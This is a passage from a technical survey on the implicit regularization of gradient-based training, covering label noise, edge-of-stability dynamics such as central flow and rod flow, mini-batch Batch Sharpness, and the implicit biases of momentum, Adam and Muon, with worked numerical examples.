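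Li, Wang and Arora proved a similar result for the diagonal linear network, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², in which gradient flow favours sparse weights only when the initialization is small. With label noise and a small enough step size, training recovers sparse true weights from almost any initialization. It needs on the order of r·log d examples, the same order as the minimum-ℓ1 solution.

The trace penalizes a weight more heavily when its input is larger. With x = (1, 2) and target 5, the trace is 4(u₁² + v₁²) + 16(u₂² + v₂²), and its smallest value for a given w is 4|w₁| + 16|w₂|. This is 20 for the solution w = (5, 0) and 40 for w = (0, 2.5), so label noise favours (5, 0), whereas gradient flow from small weights approaches (0, 2.5). In Li, Wang and Arora's theorem, the inputs are random with equal variance, so the coefficients are nearly equal and the penalty is close to the plain ℓ1 norm.

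### Noise of other kinds

Label noise is a special case because its covariance at zero loss is a multiple of the Hessian, which makes the weights drift towards a smaller Hessian trace. Li, Wang and Arora derived the drift along the zero-loss set for any noise covariance. If the noise has the same strength in every direction, the weights move randomly along this set and also drift towards smaller values of the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues.

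For general noise, there may be no fixed penalty that describes the drift. Damian and colleagues show that near any point the drift follows the gradient of a weighted Hessian trace, but the weights depend on the point. They construct an example in which mini-batch SGD cycles forever. No fixed penalty can account for this, because it would have to fall all the way around the cycle and still return to its starting value.

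The curvature penalty also depends on the optimizer. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) proves that, under label noise, Adam reduces the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries instead of the trace.

### Uneven label noise leads to sharper solutions

Blanc and colleagues observe that training with label noise is equivalent to plain SGD on a data set that contains each input twice, with targets y + σ and y − σ. No model can fit both targets, so the gradients do not vanish. Real data that a model cannot fit exactly also keep SGD noisy, but this noise may be stronger in some outputs than in others.

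In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) analyze a network of several linear layers with several outputs, using the modified loss that includes the mean squared mini-batch gradient. As η goes to zero, the minimizers of this loss are the minimizers of L with the smallest *gradient fluctuation*, the average squared gradient. They then solve for the Hessian trace, their measure of sharpness, at these weights.

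A case with two layers and two outputs is simple enough to check by hand. The inputs have two uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, and each target is the matching input coordinate plus noise, of variance 1 for the first output and σ² for the second. The first layer multiplies coordinate i by pᵢ and the second layer multiplies it by 1/pᵢ, so the predictions are the same for every choice of p₁ and p₂. The gradient fluctuation is

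(1 + σ²)(p₁² + p₂²) + 2(1/p₁² + σ²/p₂²),

and the Hessian trace is 2(p₁² + p₂² + 1/p₁² + 1/p₂²). The trace is smallest, at 8, when both pᵢ are 1. The fluctuation is smallest when p₁⁴ = 2/(1 + σ²) and p₂⁴ = 2σ²/(1 + σ²).

| Noise variance of the second output | p₁² | p₂² | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 1.41 | 18.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 1.41 | 145.7 |

The smallest fluctuation coincides with the smallest trace when the outputs are equally noisy, but not when their noise differs. This is because the gradient for a second-layer weight is the activity of a hidden unit times the error of an output. The hidden unit that carries the first coordinate also connects to the noisy second output, and its activity scales the noise in that connection's gradient. Shrinking p₁ reduces this noise. To keep its prediction, the network must then use a large second-layer weight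 1/p₁, which raises the curvature but adds little noise because it backpropagates only the error of the quiet output.

For networks of any depth, Xu and colleagues prove that the final trace is the smallest possible exactly when the label noise is equally strong and uncorrelated across outputs. Otherwise the trace grows at least like the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest noise variances, and at most like the ratio itself. The final trace does not depend on the starting weights. Training can therefore lower the curvature from a sharp start and raise it from a flat one on the same data, so a rise or fall in curvature during one run is not enough to tell which solutions SGD favours.

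They also found that more uneven label noise led to sharper solutions in ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers, for both regression and classification. In the linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent stopped the sharpening, which is evidence that mini-batch noise caused it. They suggest that language models may have very uneven noise across outputs, because common function words are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs.

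The theory assumes that training reaches a minimum of the modified loss, without describing how, and keeps only the leading term in η. Xu and colleagues think that very large steps might suppress the sharpening, and their analysis does not cover training at the edge of stability.

### When SGD favours flat minima

With small steps, SGD moves toward flat minima only under fairly specific conditions. The gradient noise must persist at the minimum, which excludes plain mini-batch training that has fitted every example. Training must continue for on the order of 1/η² steps after the loss stops falling. The strength of the noise must also be proportional to the curvature.

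Label noise meets the last condition for models with a single output, and according to Xu and colleagues, all the earlier theorems on label noise assume a single output. With several outputs, if the remaining errors average to zero and are independent of the input, the gradient fluctuation lies between the trace times the smallest noise variance and the trace times the largest. A small fluctuation therefore implies a small trace when these variances are nearly equal, but if the largest is 100 times the smallest, a solution with the smallest fluctuation can have a trace up to 100 times the minimum.

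## Large step sizes and the limit on sharpness

Once a network's sharpness S rises to 2/η, a limit on the sharpness describes the path of full-batch gradient descent much better than the gradient-norm penalty does.

### Sharpness rises to 2/η and hovers there

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues described this pattern in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) and found it across architectures, data sets and loss functions. With a constant step size η, the sharpness grows early in training, which they called progressive sharpening. When it reaches 2/η, it stops growing and hovers near that value. The loss then goes up and down over a few steps but keeps falling over longer stretches. They named this phase the edge of stability.

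A quadratic loss has no such phase, because its curvature is constant and training diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Cohen and colleagues show how a network avoids this divergence. They trained a Vision Transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers, on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, which set the limit at 200. The sharpness passed 200 at about step 2,900, the weights began to oscillate with growing amplitude, and the loss rose. Then the sharpness quickly dropped below 200, the oscillations died down, and the cycle started again.

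The rise in sharpness remains unexplained. Theoretical work on this phase mostly assumes the rise and explains why it stops at 2/η.

### How an oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee traced the drop to the third-order term of the loss in *Self-Stabilization* (2023). Let w̄ be the centre of the oscillation and u the unit eigenvector of the Hessian H(w̄) with eigenvalue S. If the weights are at w̄ + xu, the gradient there is

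∇L(w̄ + xu) = ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄) + terms of order x³.

1. The term xSu is H applied to the displacement. It pulls the weights back towards the centre, and when S is above 2/η a step overshoots by more than the original distance.
2. The next term is ½x² times the gradient of uᵀHu, with u fixed.
3. That gradient equals ∇S. Since S is the largest value of uᵀHu over all unit vectors, a small change in u has no first-order effect on it, and only the change in H counts.

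The term xSu changes sign with x, so it largely cancels over two steps. The term ½x²∇S has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so each step also moves the weights by −½ηx²∇S, which is a step of gradient descent on the sharpness. This effect grows with x², so it is negligible while the oscillation is small and strong once the oscillation is large, which accounts for the sudden drops.

The drift under label noise comes from the same term, but here the step size alone displaces the weights from the valley floor.

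### The central flow

The oscillation and the sharpness influence each other in a way that is hard to follow step by step, especially when several directions oscillate at once. Cohen and colleagues average over the oscillation instead. The average of x is zero by definition of the centre. If σ² denotes the average of x², the average gradient is ∇L + ½σ²∇S, and the centre approximately follows

dw/dt = −∇L(w) − ½σ²∇S(w).

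The chain rule gives the rate at which the sharpness changes along this path:

dS/dt = −∇S·∇L − ½σ²‖∇S‖².

The first term is progressive sharpening, which is positive when gradient flow would raise S. Experiments show that the sharpness stays near 2/η, so the two terms must cancel on average. Only one variance achieves that:

σ² = −2(∇S·∇L)/‖∇S‖².

Substituting it gives the central flow for one oscillating direction. The argument is heuristic because it assumes that the sharpness stays at 2/η. But the formula has no free parameter, and in the Vision Transformer run it matched the smoothed variance of the actual oscillations.

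### A limit instead of a penalty

With this σ², and with n = ∇S/‖∇S‖ as the direction in which sharpness rises fastest, the central flow becomes

dw/dt = −∇L + (∇L·n)n.

This is gradient flow without its component along n, so the weights slide along the surface S = 2/η. If gradient flow alone would lower the sharpness, the formula for σ² gives a negative number. The variance is then zero, and training leaves the edge and follows gradient flow again. The complete rule is gradient flow confined to the weights with S(w) ≤ 2/η.

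Damian, Nichani and Lee had already proved a discrete version for one unstable direction, under assumptions about the loss that include progressive sharpening. Under these assumptions, gradient descent stays close to the path of an algorithm that projects the weights back onto the allowed set after every step. Their set also requires the gradient to have no component along u. This condition excludes some models, and the central flow does not need it.

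In the central flow, σ²/2 is also the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint S ≤ 2/η. At a minimum of L under this constraint, the weights satisfy ∇L + μ∇S = 0 for some multiplier μ ≥ 0, which is zero unless S = 2/η. The multiplier is the strength that a penalty on sharpness would need to hold the weights at the limit. This strength adjusts automatically, as the oscillation grows or shrinks until it is just large enough to offset progressive sharpening.

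The limit can be written as a penalty R(w) that is zero where S ≤ 2/η and infinite elsewhere. The loss and η determine R before training starts, so this is a path claim with a definite R. A fixed multiple of the sharpness could not replace R, because σ² changes during training. R does not rank the solutions within the limit. For example, in the two-weight model that predicts abx, η = 0.18 gives a limit of 11.1, so R is zero at both the fit that gradient flow reached (sharpness 4.57) and the fit that gradient descent reached (sharpness 5.43).

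At a given training time t, the step size affects the central flow only through the sharpness limit 2/η. A larger η reaches the same t in fewer steps but shrinks the region in which the weights can move. Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss never rises along the central flow and never falls faster than it would under gradient flow from the same point.

### Two weights at the limit

The loss L = ½yx² − gy shows the whole mechanism with two weights, x and y. The curvature in the x direction is y, and the term −gy makes the loss fall as y grows, which produces progressive sharpening. With g = 0.5 and η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent is

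x → (1 − 0.1y)x, y → y + 0.1(0.5 − ½x²).

At x = 0 and y > 0 the sharpness is y, so ∇S = (0, 1) and ∇L = (0, −0.5), and the formula predicts σ² = 2g = 1. If training starts at (1, 20), each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.1y = −1 and leaves y unchanged. So x alternates between +1 and −1 while y stays at 20, which is 2/η. Gradient flow from (0, 20) would raise y forever at a rate of 0.5, whereas the central flow stays at that point.

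The loss is −10 at the centre and 0 at both points that training visits. Cohen and colleagues estimate the average loss of an oscillating run as the loss at the centre plus σ²/η, which here is −10 + 10 = 0. They compare the lower loss at the centre to the loss obtained by averaging the weights over many steps or reducing the step size.

The averages hold up even if training starts out of balance. The table follows a run from (0.5, 20).

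| Step | Size of x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 20.00 |
| 21 | 1.01 | 20.60 |
| 34 | 1.72 | 19.96 |
| 46 | 0.96 | 19.27 |
| 68 | 0.35 | 20.01 |

The oscillation grows while y is above 20, and its growth then pushes y below 20. Over these 68 steps, x² averages 0.998 and y averages 19.96, close to the predicted 1 and 20, although the two are almost never both near those values at the same step.

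The loops do not settle down, because small deviations from the balanced cycle grow by about 0.5% per step, making the second loop wider than the first. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, notes that a loss of this form lacks the damping seen in deep learning. Adding a term in x³ to the loss provides this damping. With a small slope in x as well, the simulated weights settle at the limit after a few fluctuations.

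Berthier also identifies a regime in which the central flow is the limit of gradient descent. The usual limit of small η does not work, because 2/η then goes to infinity and training never reaches the edge of stability. Berthier keeps η fixed and writes the loss as a steep valley plus ε times a gentle slope along its floor. As ε shrinks, the dynamics separate into three time scales. The weights jump from one side of the valley to the other at every step, the cycles in oscillation size and sharpness take on the order of 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. To leading order, the drift is gradient flow along the valley floor, restricted to the region where sharpness is at most 2/η.

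The derivation matches terms of equal order but does not prove convergence. It also assumes that the limiting path stays within the sharpness limit, and Berthier points out that this fails for some artificial losses.

### Several sharp directions, and tests on networks

In real training, a second eigenvalue of the Hessian often reaches 2/η after the first, and then a third. The variance σ² then becomes a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how strongly the weights oscillate along each of these directions and how the oscillations correlate. Cohen and colleagues require Σ to be a valid covariance matrix, to involve only directions whose Hessian eigenvalue is at 2/η, and to keep every Hessian eigenvalue from rising past 2/η. These conditions determine Σ uniquely, and the result is again gradient flow confined to S ≤ 2/η. In the Vision Transformer run, with three Hessian eigenvalues at 2/η,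 each eigenvalue of Σ matched the average squared oscillation along the corresponding eigenvector, even though the individual swings looked erratic.

Experiments tested the central flow on six kinds of network. A convolutional network, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer classified images from part of CIFAR-10, while three sequence networks (an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba model) learned to sort. Each network was trained separately with the squared loss and the cross-entropy loss. The central flow generally stayed close to the weights of gradient descent, much closer than gradient flow did. It also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the networks' outputs. The networks were small because simulating the flow requires the top eigenvectors and third derivatives of the loss throughout training.

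The approximation degrades in several situations:

- At larger step sizes the error accumulates faster. With very large steps, gradient descent sometimes diverges in the middle of training, which the central flow never does.
- When a cubic approximation does not capture the loss around the centre, the flow predicts the wrong Σ, and the error builds up over long runs.
- Components with kinks, such as ReLU or max pooling, reduce the accuracy. As Cohen and colleagues gradually changed a smooth activation function into ReLU, the match worsened steadily.
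- Very large spikes in the gradient can throw training off the predicted path.

The second and fourth problems were more common with the cross-entropy loss than with the squared loss, and Cohen and colleagues could not explain why.

Adding a fourth-order term, ¼x⁴, to the loss in the worked example shows one way the cubic approximation fails. With this term, x can still alternate between +1 and −1, but only if y is 19. The sharpness at the centre, x = 0, therefore settles at 19, while the central flow would hold it at 20. The curvature along the step is 19 + 3x², which averages exactly 20 between −1 and +1.

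### Curvature along the steps

That last average is no accident. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, derives it from a function of two weight vectors called the *edge coupling*:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η).

The gradient of A with respect to w is zero exactly when w′ = w − η∇L(w), that is, when w′ is the gradient descent iterate after w. If the gradient with respect to w′ is also zero, the next step leads from w′ back to w. So when both gradients are zero, either training has stopped or gradient descent is in a two-step cycle, like the one between +1 and −1.

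Let dₖ = wₖ₊₁ − wₖ be a step, and let rₖ be the curvature of the loss along it, averaged with more weight near its start. Since the gradient at wₖ is −dₖ/η, Taylor's formula gives the exact change in loss:

L(wₖ₊₁) − L(wₖ) = −½‖dₖ‖²(2/η − rₖ).

The loss falls if rₖ is below 2/η and rises if it is above. Adding up the first K steps gives

Σₖ ‖dₖ‖²(2/η − rₖ) = 2(L(w₀) − L(w_K)).

If the loss stays bounded, so does the right side. If the squared step lengths also sum to infinity, the average of rₖ weighted by ‖dₖ‖² approaches 2/η.

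The theorem does not apply to training that converges quickly. In the least-squares example with x = (1, 2), target 5 and η = 0.1, the curvature along every step is 5, far below 2/η = 20. The squared step lengths add up to only 5/3, and 5/3 × (20 − 5) = 25, which is twice the initial loss of 12.5, as the identity requires. The identity implies that either the steps shrink to zero or the average curvature along them approaches 2/η.

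Litman presents the result as the reason training reaches 2/η from any starting point. It shows that training cannot take sizeable steps indefinitely along directions of much lower curvature, but it doesn't explain why the sharpness of a network rises while its steps are still shrinking. Litman also acknowledges that the theorem does not predict how long training stays near 2/η, or how the loss falls there. The theorem requires a smooth loss, which excludes ReLU networks.

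### Rod flow

The central flow tracks only the average size of the oscillation. *Rod flow*, which Regis and Chewi introduced in February 2026, also tracks how the oscillation grows and decays. It treats two successive iterates as the ends of a rod and follows the midpoint w̄ and half the difference between the ends, δ.

Marion's *Edge Flow* (2026), a competing model with an explicit direction and size for the oscillation, exposed a flaw in the original version. When training entered the edge of stability, rod flow let the sharpness drift well past 2/η. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, found the cause. The original rod's length also included the steady movement downhill, which is about as large as the oscillation when the oscillation first takes hold. Their new version removes this movement by starting from the edge coupling, rewritten for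 the midpoint and half-difference:

Ψ(w̄, δ) = ½[L(w̄ + δ) + L(w̄ − δ)] − ‖δ‖²/η.

When the Hessians at the two ends agree, a stable two-step cycle is a minimum of Ψ in w̄ and a maximum in δ. The new rod flow therefore descends in w̄ and ascends in δ:

dw̄/dt = −½[∇L(w̄ + δ) + ∇L(w̄ − δ)]

dδ/dt = ½[∇L(w̄ + δ) − ∇L(w̄ − δ)] − (2/η)δ.

For small δ, the second equation is approximately dδ/dt = (H − (2/η)I)δ, so the oscillation grows along directions with curvature above 2/η and decays along the others. In the worked example, the equations reduce to dx/dt = (y − 20)x and dy/dt = 0.5 − ½x², where x is now the size of the oscillation. Both derivatives are zero at x = 1 and y = 20.

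The central flow follows from the same function. Regis and Chewi replace the loss with its quadratic approximation around w̄, which for a single sharp direction leaves

L(w̄) + ½σ²(S(w̄) − 2/η).

This is the Lagrangian for minimizing L subject to S ≤ 2/η, with σ²/2 as the multiplier. Maximizing it over σ² gives σ² = 0 when S < 2/η and has no solution when S > 2/η. When S = 2/η, every σ² ≥ 0 is a maximizer, and the variance formula gives the value that keeps S from rising further. Rod flow instead has a separate equation for the oscillation.

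Rod flow averages over the alternation between the two sides of the valley but keeps the slower cycles of oscillation and sharpness, while the central flow averages over those cycles too. Regis and Chewi checked this on a network with two eigenvalues at the limit. A rod can point in only one direction at a time, and it turned back and forth between the two sharp directions. Averaged over about 250 steps, its outer product δδᵀ nearly equalled the central flow's Σ.

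Rod flow and the central flow were tested on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer, each trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The flows were started before the sharpness reached the limit. Both stayed more than ten times closer to the centre of the gradient descent iterates than gradient flow did. Rod flow was three to four times closer than the next-best model on the first two networks, but the central flow was slightly better on the Vision Transformer. In a longer run of the fully connected network, the error grew about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the limit and doubled when a third did.

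When sharpness is below the limit, δ decays almost to zero in rod flow and then takes too long to grow back. In actual training, rounding errors of about 10⁻⁸ keep the oscillation from vanishing, so Regis and Chewi added a small floor to δ to reproduce the timing. They have not proved that either flow stays close to gradient descent, and both flows cover only full-batch training. The paper also derives flows for momentum and adaptive optimizers, which have their own limits.

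### Mini-batch training

With mini-batches, the sharpness of the full loss usually settles below 2/η, and the smaller the batch, the lower it settles. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a quantity that does reach 2/η. They found it in the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's own gradient. If L_B is the loss on batch B and H_B its Hessian, their *Batch Sharpness* is

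E[∇L_Bᵀ H_B ∇L_B] / E[‖∇L_B‖²],

where E averages over random batches. If each batch loss is roughly quadratic, a step on a batch lowers that batch's own loss on average exactly when Batch Sharpness is below 2/η. With a single batch, it is the curvature along the full gradient.

Batch Sharpness can be much higher than the sharpness of the full loss. For example, a model that predicts wx could be trained on the inputs 1 and 2, with both targets equal to zero and one example per batch. The sharpness is the average of x², which is 2.5. The batch gradients are w and 4w, with curvatures 1 and 4, so Batch Sharpness is (1 + 64)/(1 + 16) ≈ 3.8. If training held Batch Sharpness at 2/η, the sharpness would be about a third below 2/η.

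In experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Batch Sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed near that value across step sizes, batch sizes and architectures. Andreyev and Beneventano call this phase the *edge of stochastic stability*. Because the limit applies to an average over batches, a run of unusually sharp batches sometimes causes an overshoot. Batch Sharpness then spikes, drops quickly and climbs back.

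A ratio equal to 2/η does not by itself show that the step size limits curvature. Mini-batch noise makes the weights fluctuate at any constant step size, even on a quadratic loss with fixed curvature. Andreyev and Beneventano show that the ratio E[∇L_Bᵀ H ∇L_B]/‖∇L‖² is close to 2/η whenever the weights fluctuate, whatever the cause. To test whether the fluctuations came from noise alone or from curvature at its limit, they raised the step size or cut the batch size during training. Fluctuations caused only by noise grow a little and settle again, but if curvature is at its limit, the weights jump away and the loss surges. In their experiments, the loss surged only when they made the change after Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) also warns that an oscillating loss is not a reliable sign of the limit in mini-batch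 training.

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) adds noise to the feedback between oscillation and sharpness to derive how far below 2/η the full-batch sharpness settles. Let α = −∇L·∇S be the strength of progressive sharpening, β the squared length of the component of ∇S perpendicular to u, and v the variance of the mini-batch gradient along u.

1. The sharpness is steady when the average of x² is 2α/β, just as in full-batch training.
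2. If the sharpness differs from 2/η by e, each step multiplies x² by (1 + ηe)², and the noise adds η²v on average.
3. For x² to stay at 2α/β, the factor must be below 1, so e is negative. To first order, e = −ηβv/(4α).

Noise drives part of the oscillation, so the oscillation can continue with the curvature below the limit. In the worked example, α = 0.5 and β = 1, so gradient noise of variance v = 20 along x would lower the level of y from 20 to about 19. Halving the batch size roughly doubles v and therefore the gap. The formula depends on progressive sharpening, whose strength is α. As α goes to zero, the gap grows without bound because nothing offsets the noise, and the sharpness keeps drifting down, as it does under label noise.

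Liao and colleagues report that the predicted and measured gaps agree for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10. They also prove that SGD stays close to a simplified system with this feedback for a limited number of steps when the noise is small. The proof allows only one eigenvalue near the limit, and they derive the formula from the simplified system by treating x and the sharpness as independent.

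No one has derived a mini-batch counterpart of the central flow. Andreyev and Beneventano prove that oscillations are unstable when Batch Sharpness exceeds 2/η, but only experiments support the claim that Batch Sharpness rises to that level during training and stays there. How far the full-batch sharpness lies below 2/η also depends on the path of training. A natural candidate is gradient flow confined to weights with Batch Sharpness at most 2/η, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that SGD oscillates around any single deterministic path. They suggest that an equation might still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs, even if it cannot predict the weights.

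## Momentum, Adam and Muon

Practitioners usually train large networks with optimizers that average past gradients, rescale them, or both. Each of these changes to gradient descent alters the implied penalty. Much of the theory assumes full batches or very small steps, so it covers only part of language model training.

### The update rules

Momentum adds up past gradients with weights that decay by a factor β, often 0.9:

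wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η(∇L(wₖ) + β∇L(wₖ₋₁) + β²∇L(wₖ₋₂) + …).

If the gradient stays constant, the weighted sum of past gradients approaches ∇L/(1 − β), so momentum then moves like gradient descent with the *effective step size* η′ = η/(1 − β).

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient g and one of g²:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g², w ← w − η·m/√(v + ε).

Adam also corrects m, its running average of the gradient g, and v, its running average of g², for starting at zero. The constant ε prevents division by zero. The usual defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. RMSProp is Adam with β₁ = 0. AdamW also shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step. When gradients change slowly and ε is negligible, m/√v is close to the sign of g, so every weight moves by about η however small its gradient is.

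Muon, a newer optimizer, updates each weight matrix as a whole. It averages the gradients and steps along −UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the average. This sets every nonzero singular value to 1. If the average is a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 0.1, gradient descent moves the first entry 100 times as far as the second, while Muon moves both equally.

In the two-weight example with x = (1, 2) and target 5, momentum started from zero moves the weights along x and ends at (1, 2), the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. Under Adam with ε = 0, the second gradient is always twice the first, and Adam's rescaling cancels this factor. Both weights therefore get the same update at every step, so if training converges, it ends at (5/3, 5/3), the exact fit whose largest weight is smallest. With several examples, the ratio between the gradients changes during training,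 so this argument no longer applies.

### Momentum and the gradient-norm penalty

Momentum strengthens the gradient-norm penalty because the older gradients in the sum belong to weights that training has already left.

1. Each recent step moved the weights by about −η′∇L, so j steps ago they were near w + jη′∇L.
2. The gradient there was about ∇L + jη′H∇L. Weighting by β^j and summing over j gives a total step of −η′(∇L + η′·β/(1 − β)·H∇L).
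3. This is gradient descent with step size η′ on L + (η′/2)·β/(1 − β)·‖∇L‖².
4. Gradient descent with step size η′ has its own gradient-norm penalty, (η′/4)‖∇L‖². The two add up to

(η′/4) · (1 + β)/(1 − β) · ‖∇L‖².

*How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2025) derives the first three steps as a case of a general method for optimizers that use past gradients. *Implicit regularization in Heavy-ball momentum accelerated stochastic gradient descent* (Ghosh, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) proves the total. At β = 0.9, momentum makes the penalty 19 times stronger than gradient descent with the same effective step size. Ghosh and colleagues also trained the model that predicts abx from the same starting point with β = 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, keeping η′ at 0.01. The final weights were shorter for larger β.

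The formula holds only over a narrow range of curvatures. On the quadratic ½Sw² with β = 0.9 and ηS = 0.001, the weight decays 11.9% faster than under gradient flow, while the penalty predicts 9.5%. The expansion behind the penalty converges only for ηS below (1 − √β)², which is 0.0026 at β = 0.9. Above that value the weight oscillates around the minimum, which no smooth descent on a modified loss can reproduce. Gradient descent with momentum stays stable up to ηS = 2(1 + β) = 3.8, more than a thousand times higher. For plain gradient descent, the expansion converges up to half the stability limit.

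*Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent* proves that for small enough η, full-batch momentum quickly settles into a state where the accumulated gradient depends only on the current weights. From then on, its steps are exactly those of gradient descent on a modified loss. The paper also finds that no modified loss describes the path beyond the first correction, but that result applies to gradient flow, the smooth curve through the steps, so it doesn't contradict the first.

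With mini-batches, momentum changes the two parts of the penalty differently. Rewritten in terms of η′, the average that Ghosh and colleagues derive is

L + (η′/4) · [ (1 + β)/(1 − β) · ‖∇L‖² + V ],

where V is the variance of the mini-batch gradients. The coefficient of V is the same as without momentum. This fits what happens near zero loss, where only the noise matters: Li and colleagues, in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, cite proofs that momentum leaves SGD's slow drift towards flatter solutions unchanged.

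### Stopping momentum early

For least squares, Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022), in *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, compare momentum with ridge regression. As η shrinks, momentum approaches the equation

d²w/dt² + μ·dw/dt = −∇L(w),

where μ = (1 − β)/√η acts as friction. Here t is the number of iterations times √η, not times η as elsewhere. The weights start at rest and accelerate, so at first the coordinate in a direction of variance s reaches a fraction ½t²s of its final value. Ridge with a large λ keeps a fraction of about s/λ. The two match if λ = 2/t², or t = √(2/λ). With η = λ = 0.01, momentum reaches the matching point after about 141 iterations, compared with 10,000 for gradient descent.

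Wang and colleagues state that under this matching the expected error of momentum is at most 1.54 times that of ridge. When both methods are tuned and the signal has no preferred direction, the ratio is at most 1.035. The corresponding bounds for gradient flow are 1.69 and 1.21. In their simulation with 1,000 examples and 500 weights, the largest ratio along the path was 1.11 for momentum and 1.37 for gradient descent.

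They found the constants in these bounds numerically, and the bounds hold if the friction μ is close to 2√s, the lowest friction at which the weights do not overshoot. The simulations set μ to 2√s + 0.001 separately for each direction, which ordinary momentum with a single β cannot do. The theorem requires only that μ exceed 2√s, which is not enough for the bounds to hold. With s = 1, μ = 20 and t = 10, momentum has recovered 39% of the coefficient, while ridge keeps 98%. Without noise, momentum's squared error is then about 960 times ridge's. The 1.54 bound therefore does not apply to momentum as people normally use it.

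### Adam can favour large gradients

The same reasoning about old gradients applies to Adam, but Adam uses them twice, in the numerator and in the denominator. Suppose each recent step moved every weight by about η against the sign of its gradient. Then i steps ago the gradient was about g + iηd, where d = H·sign(g) is the gradient of ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Averaging over the past adds ηd·β₁/(1 − β₁) to the numerator and a similar term with β₂ to the denominator. To first order, weight j moves by

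−(η/|gⱼ|) · (gⱼ + η·[β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)]·dⱼ).

Adam therefore behaves like a version of itself without memory, applied to the modified loss

L + η·[β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)]·‖∇L‖₁.

With the default settings the bracket is 9 − 999 = −990, and because it is negative, Adam favours regions with large gradients. If gradients have been shrinking, the older, larger ones in the denominator shorten the step, and with β₂ = 0.999 they persist for about a thousand steps. Many language-model developers set β₂ to 0.95, which changes the bracket to −10.

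*On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida, 2024) proves this with ε included. The one-norm becomes Σ√(gⱼ² + ε), and the β₂ term is multiplied by gⱼ²/(gⱼ² + ε). At the default settings, the bracket changes sign once |gⱼ| falls below about 0.1·√ε. When all gradient components are far below √ε, Adam acts like momentum and penalizes the squared length of the gradient. Setting β₁ = 0 gives the result for RMSProp and removes the only positive term in the bracket.

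The experiments trained a ResNet-50, simpler convolutional networks and Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam. Raising β₂ raised the smoothed one-norm and lowered test accuracy, and raising β₁ did the opposite, as the formula predicts. The experiments left out settings in which the loss spiked, because a smooth path cannot describe training in those settings.

The first-order formula can be far off at the default settings. For L = ½w² at w = 1 with η = 0.001, it gives a step of 1% of η, while the exact averages give 45% if the weight has been moving at a constant speed of η per step. Cattaneo and colleagues warn that their error bound grows without limit as ε shrinks. They also point out that Adam often generalizes better than SGD on transformers. Their account could explain this by the long time language models spend close to an exact fit, where the effect disappears, but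 they consider that explanation incomplete.

In the memory paper, Cattaneo and Shigida extend the result to AdamW, where weight decay adds a term with the same bracket. They compare AdamW with Lion, an optimizer that steps along the sign of an average of gradients. Old gradients rarely change that sign, so Lion has almost no such correction. They suggest this may partly explain why Lion reportedly generalizes better than AdamW.

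### Mini-batch noise reverses the effect of β₂

Full-batch theory thus suggests that β₂ should be close to β₁. Cattaneo and Shigida find in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026) that this advice holds only for large batches. They average Adam's correction over all orders of shuffled batches and expand it to second order in the noise, which adds five terms to the full-batch term. They drop two of these because their coefficients are small, and a third because they argue heuristically that it has no consistent direction. In the other two, they replace each weight's ratio of noise to signal with one global ratio, the *simple noise scale* Γ/‖∇L‖². This is the batch size at which the variance of the mini-batch gradient equals the squared length of the full gradient.

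After these simplifications, one coefficient multiplies the one-norm of the gradient. With β₁ = 0.9, raising β₂ lowers this coefficient if the batch size is above about twice the noise scale and increases it if the batch size is below that. For small batches, the default β₂ = 0.999 therefore gives a stronger preference for flat regions than a lower value would. The paper predicts only the direction of this effect, not the best setting.

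The reversal appeared in a small transformer that they trained on WikiText-2 until it overfitted. A larger β₂ mostly improved the best validation score at small batch sizes and worsened it at large ones. They also trained a 280-million-parameter Llama model on about 25 billion tokens without repeating any data, and the effect of β₂ on the gradient's one-norm and on the sharpness again reversed between a small and a large batch size. This setup is much closer to how developers train language models than full-batch training on CIFAR-10 is, although the theory still assumes small steps.

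### Adam's sharpness measure near zero loss

The corrections above describe training over about 1/η steps. Li and colleagues study a much longer period, about 1/η² steps, after the loss has come close to zero. Under label noise, SGD then drifts towards a smaller Hessian trace, ΣHⱼⱼ, whereas Adam drifts towards a smaller Σ√Hⱼⱼ.

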